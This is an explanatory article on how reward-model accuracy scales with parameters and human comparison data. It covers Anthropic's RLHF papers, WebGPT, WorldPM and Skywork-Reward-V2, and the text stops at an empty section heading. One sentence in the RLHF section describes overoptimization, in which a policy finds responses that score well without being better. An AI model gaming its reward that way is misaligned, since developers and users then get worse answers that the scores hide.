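# How Preference Model Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Data

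## What a preference model is and how its accuracy is measured

A preference model is a language model trained to predict which of two AI responses a person would prefer. Many papers call it a reward model. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a numerical score, and training adjusts the model so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. AI companies use the scores to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to pick the best of several draft answers.

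In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported training preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and also with the logarithm of the number of human judgments in the training data. The importance of this finding depends on what accuracy measures and how much accuracy can improve.

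### Comparisons and scores

The training data consist of comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a model and, at every turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, which counts as the worse of the two. Workers could also grade how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used the grades only to discard the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

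The company mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A label therefore records which response a worker liked when reading, and a preference model that predicts labels well has learned the workers' tastes, including their mistakes.

To produce a score, the network first breaks the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. An ordinary language model uses this list to predict the next token. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a "value head", a small extra layer that turns the list at the final token into one number, *r*. The score comes from the final token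 because the network has processed the whole response only at that point. The network processes the two responses separately, each attached to the same prompt. Adding a special token to mark the end of the text sometimes improved performance.

### The pairwise loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was, called the loss. For a comparison in which the person preferred the "good" response to the "bad" one, Askell and colleagues used

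loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

with the natural logarithm, averaged over all the pairs in a batch. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests, which converts a gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made.

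If two responses have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person did prefer the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, and a score is meaningful only relative to another score. Bai and colleagues also convert scores to Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, with one point of score equal to about 174 Elo points.

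Each training step widens or narrows the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the person rejected. In the example, a person who agrees with the model widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a person who disagrees narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If many people judge the same pair and 73% prefer the first response, the widening steps are more frequent but smaller, so the two effects cancel and the gap settles at 1. A preference model with enough data and capacity should therefore learn gaps that match how divided people are.

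This works only partly in practice. Bai and colleagues checked how often the higher-scored response was the preferred one at each size of gap. The frequencies matched the formula very well for models trained on helpfulness data alone, but models trained on a mix of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs that split annotators with pairs on which nobody opposed the majority, and found that preference models gave both kinds similar gaps, even after training on every annotator's individual label. Both findings can be true because a model's probabilities can be right on average across thousands of pairs even if its score gaps don't distinguish the pairs people disagree on.

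### Accuracy and its ceiling

A preference model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (ones not used in training) in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the score difference doesn't affect accuracy, so a preferred response that scores 0.01 higher counts the same as one that scores 5 higher. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test comparisons and about 0.5 with 10,000, which matters if a larger model gains only a point or two.

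No preference model can reach 100% accuracy where people disagree. Suppose that 80% of people share the majority view on half of all pairs, and 60% do on the other half. Each label comes from one person picked at random. A model does best by always siding with the majority, which gives it an expected accuracy of 80% on the first half and 60% on the second, or 70% overall.

The loss has a floor for the same reason. Gaps of 1.39 and 0.41 reproduce the 80% and 60% and give the lowest possible average loss, 0.587, compared with 0.693 for a model that always outputs a gap of zero. A model with a gap of 0.01 in the right direction on every pair would also score 70% accuracy, but its loss would be 0.691, so loss can keep improving after accuracy has stopped.

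Real comparisons vary at least this much. Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one pair of summaries that split annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they all agreed. Researchers sometimes include this variation when they simulate annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the chance of a correct label depend on the true difference in quality, so the simulated annotators mislabel close pairs most often.

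People do not reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The sample is small, so the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, some of the noise in preference data evidently comes from inconsistency within a single person, and knowing more about that person would not remove it.

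The ceiling on a model's accuracy is usually higher than an agreement rate like this. In the invented population above, two people picked at random agree on 60% of pairs, while a model can reach 70%, because the model can always predict the majority's choice and a random person often chooses differently. In general, if two people drawn from the same population agree on a share *a* of pairs, the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's label is between *a* and ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1)). For an agreement rate of 68%, the ceiling is therefore between 68% and 80%.

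Bai and colleagues found lower agreement at Anthropic, about 63% between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, which would put the ceiling on accuracy between 63% and 75%. That range is a weak estimate of the limit on Anthropic's results because researchers and crowdworkers may have had different standards, which would lower their agreement without making crowdworkers any harder to predict. The 63% figure also comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample because the preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

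The highest possible accuracy depends on how the labels are made. If each label in the invented population were the majority vote of three people instead of one person's choice, the ceiling would rise from 70% to 77%, and with larger panels it would approach 100%. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) gives a real example, in which a language model judged persuasive arguments rather than chat responses. Any two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, but the model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. Discarding close calls also raises the ceiling. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong ones, because the slight ones had proved so inconsistent. The difference between 72% accuracy on one dataset and 65% on another may therefore reflect the datasets more than the models.

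Estimating the accuracy ceiling properly requires several labels per pair, because too few labels bias the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem for emotion labels. If a dataset has only one label per pair, we can't directly tell whether low accuracy comes from a weak model or noisy labels.

### Log-linear growth and power laws

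Researchers describe improvement with scale using one of two curves. A quantity is log-linear if it rises by a fixed *amount* each time the input grows by a fixed factor, and it follows a power law if it changes by a fixed *proportion* each time. Researchers often plot accuracy as log-linear and usually model loss as a power law. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and lowers loss by 10%.

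| Comparisons | Accuracy (log-linear) | Loss (power law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.650 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 0.585 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 0.527 |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 0.474 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 105% | 0.252 |

If *D* is the number of comparisons, the accuracy column is 45 + 5 log₁₀ *D* and the loss column is proportional to *D* to the power −0.046.

The last row shows the problem with the straight line, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% or the ceiling set by disagreement, which was 70% in the earlier example. With that ceiling, the line in the table would have to stop at 100,000 comparisons, and the real curve would start to bend before then. A log-linear formula, including the one Anthropic fitted, can describe only a middle stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight. A power law for loss works better because it never drops below zero, but disagreement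 also keeps the loss above some minimum. Researchers who want to extrapolate usually add a constant to the power law to represent that minimum.

### What the scores are for

In RLHF, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores the response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many prompts, this moves the policy away from the model it started as, and KL divergence measures how far. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses the trained policy writes. The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the starting model wrote each of two responses half the time and the trained policy always writes the first, it is log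 2, or about 0.69.

Developers watch this number because a preference model is reliable only on responses similar to those it learned from. A policy that drifts far enough can find responses that score well without being any better, a failure called overoptimization. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = score − λ × KL divergence

Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might have been unnecessary.

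Best-of-*n* uses the same scores without training the policy. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Anthropic called this rejection sampling and mostly used *n* = 16 when collecting data with it. The KL divergence stays small, at most log 16 or about 2.8, because the system can only pick from the policy's own responses.

Both uses rely on the preference model to measure quality, so its errors pass into the finished assistant. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning results to improve roughly in proportion to the preference model's abilities. If they are right, a developer should want a more accurate preference model. The two obvious ways to get one are to buy more labels or to train a larger model on the existing labels.

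Labels are expensive and slow to collect. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and that delivery typically takes six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be wasted. Labels also become less useful as models change, because the best comparisons are between responses from the current family of models. A larger preference model needs no new annotators, but it takes more computing power to train and to score each response. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used about half a million prompts. Best-of-16 requires generating and scoring sixteen responses for every message, and Anthropic's crowdworkers noticed the delay.

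The slopes of the two log-linear trends help a team compare the cost of collecting more labels with the cost of training a larger model. If accuracy rises by 3 points for every tenfold increase in labels, doubling the dataset adds about 0.9 points. To gain the full 3, a team that has spent $500,000 on labels would have to spend another $4.5 million at the same price per label. If a tenfold larger model yields the same 3 points, it may well cost less. If accuracy is already close to the ceiling, neither option will help much, and the money would be better spent on having several people label each pair.

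## Anthropic's experiments of 2021 and 2022

The log-linear result rests on two papers that used the same seven language models, which Askell and colleagues described in 2021. The models have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They all have the same ratio of width to depth, and Anthropic trained each one on 400 billion tokens of text and code. The 2021 paper tested when preference modeling is worth using and introduced an extra training stage, which Anthropic used for all its 2022 preference models.

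### Ranked and binary tasks

Imitation learning, the simpler alternative to preference modeling, trains a language model to reproduce responses from a set that contains only good ones. An imitation model can still choose between two responses by picking the one with the higher average token probability. Askell and colleagues trained both kinds of model at every size and compared their accuracy.

Preference models did much better than models trained by imitation on what the paper calls ranked tasks, where quality comes in degrees, and the gap often grew with model size. The three ranked tasks were choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. The two methods performed about equally on six binary tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. For one binary task, the language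 models wrote eight attempts at each of about 500,000 Python functions, and automated tests sorted the attempts into correct and incorrect. A preference model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts was hardly better at finding correct code than a model trained to imitate the correct ones.

Imitation learning probably did worse because it makes poor use of ranked data. A developer must either keep only the best examples, which leaves few, or train the model to copy mediocre ones, whereas a preference model can learn from every pair. The helpfulness of a chat response also comes in degrees, so the finding favored preference models for chat. However, only the summary task involved people comparing text partly written by AI.

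In the same paper, contractors chatted with pairs of models and picked the better response about 6,000 times. The models' Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the plateau to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, labels from such workers become less informative as the responses improve.

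### Preference model pretraining

Because good human labels are scarce, Askell and colleagues looked for a way to learn more from each one. Their solution, preference model pretraining, comes after ordinary language model training and before training on human labels. It uses millions of comparisons that they derived from public websites:

| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
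| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the questioner accepted it |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The page section after an editor reversed suspected vandalism |

The Stack Exchange score is log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 for an accepted answer. An answer with 7 upvotes and an accepted answer with 3 upvotes both score 3, so they could not form a pair.

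Two details of the pretraining made a large difference. First, it worked better when it taught models to label single texts as good or bad instead of ranking one text above another. Models pretrained on labeling were about 5 percentage points more accurate after training on 500 pairs from the final task, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model which has learned one website's ranking must unlearn it before it can learn another. They tested this with invented rankings of 676 symbols, and models learned the final ranking more slowly the more it differed from the one in pretraining. Second, the models had to keep training on ordinary text prediction, using the better text of each pair. Without this, pretraining helped when data from the final task were very scarce but eventually did worse than no pretraining.

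When the final training used 500 pairs, preference model pretraining clearly improved accuracy in models above roughly 1 billion parameters and had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. These results are averages over summaries, event continuations and five ethics datasets, none of which involve chat.

Askell and colleagues also plotted the loss on held-out website pairs against model size. The 52-billion-parameter model did not follow the trend set by the smaller ones. They did not know why, but suggested that it might have had too little data, that the website data might be too unpredictable for further improvement, or that they might have chosen poor training settings. After training on the final tasks, larger models always had lower loss, but the loss followed a clean power law on only some datasets. The 2021 paper gives no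 log-linear formula for accuracy.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later studied this stage on a larger scale, using about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote that the 2021 paper had not explored how the stage scales, which is a little unfair, since that paper included loss curves for model size. On tests in which one response had a deliberate flaw, their models' loss fell as a power law. They found no trend on tests of subjective preference, partly because some of those tests reward a particular style. Crowdworkers' opinions of chat responses are also subjective, so website votes probably can't replace human labels collected for the purpose.

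### The 2022 data and training

For the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues collected human comparisons in stages, as better models became available to write the responses.

| Dataset | Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52-billion-parameter language model trained to act as a polite assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with best-of-*n* | 52,000 | 2,000 |
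| Online | Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

In red-teaming comparisons, workers tried to provoke harmful output. The accuracy trends come from the first two datasets, which total about 140,000 comparisons. A conversation typically produced four comparisons. The standard split kept 5% of the data for testing.

Each preference model went through language model training, preference model pretraining and then training on the human comparisons. In the last stage, it normally trained on each comparison only once, so Bai and colleagues could measure the effect of dataset size without training a new model for each size. For example, a model's accuracy after 20,000 comparisons shows what a dataset of 20,000 would achieve. They also kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, constant. Developers often reduce it toward the end of a run, and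 a model taken from the middle of such a run would perform worse than one whose training had been planned to stop there.

Bai and colleagues saw the log-linear trends when they trained on helpfulness and red-teaming data together, but the trends were more regular when they trained on either kind alone.

### The accuracy formula

For helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

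accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 72%. This is a slight extrapolation, because the largest model had 52 billion parameters.

The paper doesn't say whether the logarithm is natural or base 10, and the choice changes every slope by a factor of 2.3. The natural logarithm is more likely, because elsewhere in the paper Bai and colleagues put log(64) at about 4.2, and in base 10 it would be 1.8. A later experiment also supports this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained smaller open models on Anthropic's released comparisons and needed 10–25% of the data to exceed 95% of the final accuracy. The formula puts that threshold at about 9% of the data with natural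 logarithms and 0.4% with base 10.

| Change | Gain with natural logarithms | Gain with base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the comparisons | 1.0 points | 0.45 points |
| Twice the parameters | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Ten times the comparisons | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| From 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |

Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to invest in more data or in larger models. According to the formula, doubling the number of comparisons adds as much accuracy as making the model 4.4 times larger, whatever the base of the logarithm. Matching a tenfold increase in comparisons would take a model about 140 times larger. On these slopes, a larger model is a weak substitute for more labels, but which is the better investment depends on their relative prices.

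The gains are small in either case. If the logarithms are natural, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 207 times as much data (*e* to the power 0.08 / 0.015) to gain the 8 points that would bring it to 80% accuracy. That is roughly 17 million comparisons. If the logarithms are base 10, it would need 17 billion. Reaching 80% through model size alone, with 80,000 comparisons, would take about 9 quadrillion parameters, again assuming natural logarithms.

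The figure of 17 million is an arithmetic result, not a forecast. Rounding in the three published coefficients alone could put it anywhere from about 10 to 28 million. It is also about 180 times the amount of data Anthropic had for helpfulness, and disagreement among workers may limit accuracy to below 80%.

### Exceptions to the trend

Mixing helpfulness and red-teaming data made scaling less regular, and Bai and colleagues thought this was because the two kinds of data are so different. A refusal is often the best response to a harmful request and a poor response to an ordinary one. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on red-teaming comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model trained on both must therefore distinguish between the two kinds of request to score responses correctly.

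Larger models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. On mixed data, a larger model therefore gains accuracy partly because it better distinguishes the two kinds of request, and there is no reason to expect that gain to follow the helpfulness trend.

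The other exception is a more serious problem for extrapolation. Bai and colleagues trained the same family of models on the summary comparisons from the 2021 paper and found a sharp change in behavior between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They could not fit a simple trend to the results. They guessed that the change might be connected to the 6-billion-parameter model that had generated the data, but did not test this.

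The guess could be true if preference models much smaller than the model that wrote the responses miss differences that larger ones can detect. Anthropic's chat responses came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models, the same size as its largest preference model. A similar change in the chat data could therefore occur near or beyond the top of the tested range, where the helpfulness formula would not predict it. This is speculative, but the smooth trend up to 52 billion parameters doesn't rule it out.

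### How far the design supports the formula

The seven models span a factor of 4,000 in size, but the data span a much smaller range. The helpfulness training set had about 91,000 comparisons, so a curve that starts at 1,000 covers only a factor of about 90, which is too little to tell a straight line from a gentle bend.

Using learning curves also has drawbacks. All the points on one curve come from a single run, so a lucky or unlucky run shifts many of them together, and a smooth curve does not prove that the results are precise. Separate runs would have allowed the best settings for each dataset size. Bai and colleagues made only one pass over their data to limit overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Askell and colleagues had made four passes over their ethics datasets because repetition improved the results. If repetition also helps with small sets of chat comparisons,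 a single pass understates the accuracy they can produce and makes additional data look more valuable than it is.

Bai and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs for the accuracy curves, but the sampling error can be roughly estimated from the size of the test set. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which describes a cleaned version of the released data, lists about 2,300 and 2,700 test comparisons for the two helpfulness datasets. With 5,000 comparisons and 72% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points, while the formula predicts a gain of about 1 point for each fourfold increase in model size. All the models were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are more reliable than that standard error implies. Only repeat runs could show how much accuracy varies with chance in training. The overall rise from the smallest model to the largest is much too big to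 be sampling error, but the exact slope is uncertain.

The slope for model size may not apply to other model families. All seven models had the same design and the same 400 billion tokens of initial training, so the larger ones also used far more computing power. The formula has no term for the quality or length of that training, and a newer model with the same number of parameters could easily score higher. Some of the apparent benefit of size may also come from preference model pretraining, which in 2021 helped large models but not small ones when labels were scarce. *D* doesn't include the millions of website pairs used in that pretraining.

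The workers also changed during the project. At first, about 20 prolific crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and later hired more people through another platform. Bai and colleagues thought worker quality had probably improved over time. The formula treats all comparisons as equivalent, but extending the dataset in practice also brings in new workers and new responses.

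The choice of responses to compare can affect accuracy more than a large change in dataset size. A preference model trained on all the data, including the online set, scored 74% on base comparisons, 70% on rejection sampling comparisons and 67% on online ones. By the formula, the 7-point difference between base and online comparisons corresponds to about a hundredfold change in the number of training comparisons. Better assistants write responses that are harder to tell apart, so a team that keeps collecting data from improving assistants could see measured accuracy fall even as its preference model gets better.

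### What the models learned to predict

The 72% in the formula is how often the preference model agreed with crowdworkers, whose choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had screened the workers on their writing, not their labels. Shen and colleagues cite two earlier projects with higher agreement, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. On the comparisons behind the 63% figure, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which can happen when a model learns the majority's choice.

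*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's released data are noisy. Many of these labels are probably consistent preferences that the detection method misclassifies as noise. If they were all random mistakes, no model could match more than 61% of the labels, and Anthropic's models did considerably better than that on helpfulness.

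Bai and colleagues also checked their models against a standard other than the crowdworkers' choices, using about 200 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The 52-billion-parameter preference model chose the intended response 86% of the time, while people averaged 75% in a test run by another group. The standard error of the model's score is about 2.5 points because there were so few comparisons. The result is good evidence that the model learned something more general from the crowdworkers' labels than their personal tastes.

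The model's worst errors were three comparisons in which it confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One question asked how US presidential elections work. The better response admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The worse one claimed to have done a search and said that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs 250. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. Bai and colleagues suggested that the model made these errors because people had written the answers, while all its human-labeled training examples came from AI models. The labels may also have contributed, since the crowdworkers did little fact-checking. If so, more comparisons from the same workers would reinforce the error.

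## Training sweeps by other groups

Anthropic's slopes come from one company's comparisons and one family of language models. OpenAI had already measured slopes on two narrower tasks. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained preference models on about 16,000 comparisons between long answers that a language model wrote after searching the web. In 2024, Shen and colleagues ran a sweep over four public datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each doubling added. The Anthropic figures assume natural logarithms.

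| What doubled | Study | Responses compared | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 1.1 |
| Comparisons | Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web references | 1.8 |
| Comparisons | Bai and colleagues | Chat responses | 1.0 |
| Comparisons | Shen and colleagues | Safety-related responses (the SafeRLHF dataset) | 2.4 to 4.7, depending on the model |
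| Parameters | Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web references | 0.4 |
| Parameters | Bai and colleagues | Chat responses | 0.5 |

All of these figures come from language models that developers have long since replaced. Accuracies would be different with today's models, and the slopes may be too.

In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues took more care over labels than Anthropic did. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 63% at Anthropic. Each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount in both projects, even though cleaner labels should raise the accuracy a model can reach.

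The trade-off between data and model size differed much more. In WebGPT, doubling the comparisons was worth as much as making the model roughly 23 times larger, compared with 4.4 times in Anthropic's formula. Nakano and colleagues describe their trend for model size as noisier than the one for data, and rounding alone would allow anything from 15 to 40 times. Even so, either team could badly misallocate its budget by using the other's ratio.

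Meta trained a preference model for Llama 2 (2023), its family of open language models. According to Shen and colleagues, the preference model was still gaining accuracy at 2.9 million comparisons, about 30 times the size of Anthropic's helpfulness set. The gain from each doubling of the data may have been shrinking, however.

### Slopes on four public datasets

Shen and colleagues used datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons and four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The datasets included SafeRLHF, Anthropic's released data, UltraFeedback (in which AI models wrote and ranked the responses), and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

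Accuracy rose most steeply with added data on SafeRLHF. Models needed at least half of the dataset to reach 95% of their final accuracy, whereas a quarter or less of Anthropic's data was enough. This is probably because SafeRLHF's examples are less repetitive. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the Chatbot Arena set is about as large as SafeRLHF and has a flatter curve.

On all four datasets, larger models gained less from each doubling of the number of comparisons. Anthropic's formula can't represent this because it gives models of every size the same gain. A larger model may have already learned more of what it needs before training on comparisons, so the comparisons would add less. However, the models came from different families with very different initial training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size as well as Anthropic's did.

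RewardBench is a public test of preference models with separate scores for chat, safety and reasoning. These scores often stayed flat as the training set grew, and some fell. The choice of dataset had more effect: UltraFeedback was best for chat, Anthropic's data for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF outscored one trained on 140,000 from Anthropic. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training dataset kept rising with more data, so part of what the models learned was specific to that dataset.

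### Fifteen million Stack Exchange pairs

Wang and colleagues used much more data in the WorldPM study. They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on 15 million preference pairs, using each pair once. They had first tried 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Models trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted people's preferences between chat responses better than models trained on votes from Reddit or Quora, and training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked as well as training on the whole site.

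They then measured loss on twelve test sets of three kinds, none of which came from Stack Exchange.

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Notice a factual error inserted into a good response | Loss fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective | Pick the correct solution to a math or coding problem | 72B: loss fell on all six tests. 7B: fell slightly on two and rose on some harder ones. 1.5B: no benefit |
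| Subjective | Predict the choice of Chatbot Arena users, trained experts or GPT-4 | Loss soon leveled off or rose at all three sizes |

The subjective row is compatible with Anthropic's results, even though Anthropic's crowdworkers were also giving subjective opinions. Anthropic tested its models on comparisons from the same workers and assistants that had supplied the training data. The equivalent test for WorldPM is accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs, which rose with both data and model size. The flat curves in the subjective row show that learning more about one group's preferences doesn't necessarily help predict another's.

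Style accounts for part of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues split the held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer or the shorter one. The model learned very early in training that longer answers tend to win. At that point its accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, but only 57% on pairs where the shorter one was. Accuracy on the first group then barely changed, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

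This may be one reason accuracy curves look log-linear and their slopes differ. If the longer answer wins in 60% of test pairs, and each tenfold increase in data raises accuracy on the other 40% by 5 points, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. If the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, the same 5-point gain on the remaining 20% raises overall accuracy by only 1 point.

As training went on, the WorldPM models relied less on length and formatting. This helped on Stack Exchange but hurt where users or GPT-4 reward long, heavily formatted responses. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the human labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. More training data still did not improve the results, and they do not settle on a reason.

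Overconfidence is another possible cause, because it can raise loss without changing accuracy. If 65% of people prefer one response, a score gap of 0.62 gives the lowest expected loss, 0.647. A model with a gap of 2 in the same direction is right just as often, but its expected loss is 0.827, which is worse than guessing. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation either, since the style correction also rescaled each model's scores to fit the labels.

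Best-of-*n* gave similarly mixed results. A 7B Qwen model wrote 256 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general chat quality. WorldPM models from different points in training picked the best response, and an AI judge rated the picks. With the 72B model, results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while those on Arena-Hard kept improving until about 10 million, roughly 17 times as many. The WorldPM models increasingly picked shorter responses. Arena-Hard's instructions to its judge favor concise answers. AlpacaEval's don't, and its scores correlate strongly with response length unless corrected for it.

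Late in training, at about 12.6 million pairs, the 72B model's training loss dropped abruptly. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but the cause is uncertain because the drop happened in a single run. No curve fitted to the first 10 million pairs would have predicted it, which is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating.

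Larger models did predict subjective preferences better once they had trained on comparisons made for the purpose. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen models on three such datasets without any Stack Exchange stage. These are their accuracies on Chatbot Arena votes, corrected for style:

| Training data | 7B | 72B | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 0.4 |
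| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 0.6 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 0.6 |

The gains per doubling, calculated from the published accuracies, are very close to the 0.4 and 0.5 in the older sweeps. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the trend is a straight line. Still, the agreement is striking given that the models are several years newer and the voters are different.

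The same table suggests that the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how useful a dataset is. Preference models reached about the same accuracy with HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, which trained annotators had labeled and checked, as with UltraFeedback's 100,000.

### Curated and uncurated comparisons

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after curation. Annotators first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labeled similar pairs, with the human judgments as examples. A preference model trained on these labels flagged any of the tens of millions of remaining pairs whose labels didn't match its predictions, and language models judged those pairs again.

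One experiment compared curated and uncurated data using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. It started with a model trained on a small, carefully chosen set drawn from about 80,000 pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the model's average test score, although going from 80,000 to 12 million comparisons would add 7.5 points by Anthropic's formula. The score kept rising as curated pairs were added, and an 8B model trained on 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

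Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of labels at random, and accuracy stayed above 90% of its peak in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing is 50% accurate, which is already 71% of a 70% peak. Still, random errors do less harm than they seem to. If 75% of people prefer a response, reversing 30% of the labels leaves 60% in its favor. The majority is the same, but the model needs roughly six times as many comparisons to detect it.

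More data of the same kind reinforces systematic errors but not random ones. Liu and colleagues found signs of systematic errors in the pairs they had discarded. When they reversed the labels on some of these pairs and added them to the training data, their best 8B model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the labels had been random noise, reversing them would not have produced useful training data.

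Careful human work made the largest difference in a single round of curation, adding 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone added 0.1. In a separate test, annotators improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. The number of comparisons, *D* in Anthropic's formula, is therefore a useful variable only while labels are produced the same way. Language models also helped make the curated labels, so part of the benefit comes from the models' knowledge and not from human preferences.

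### Model size in recent sweeps

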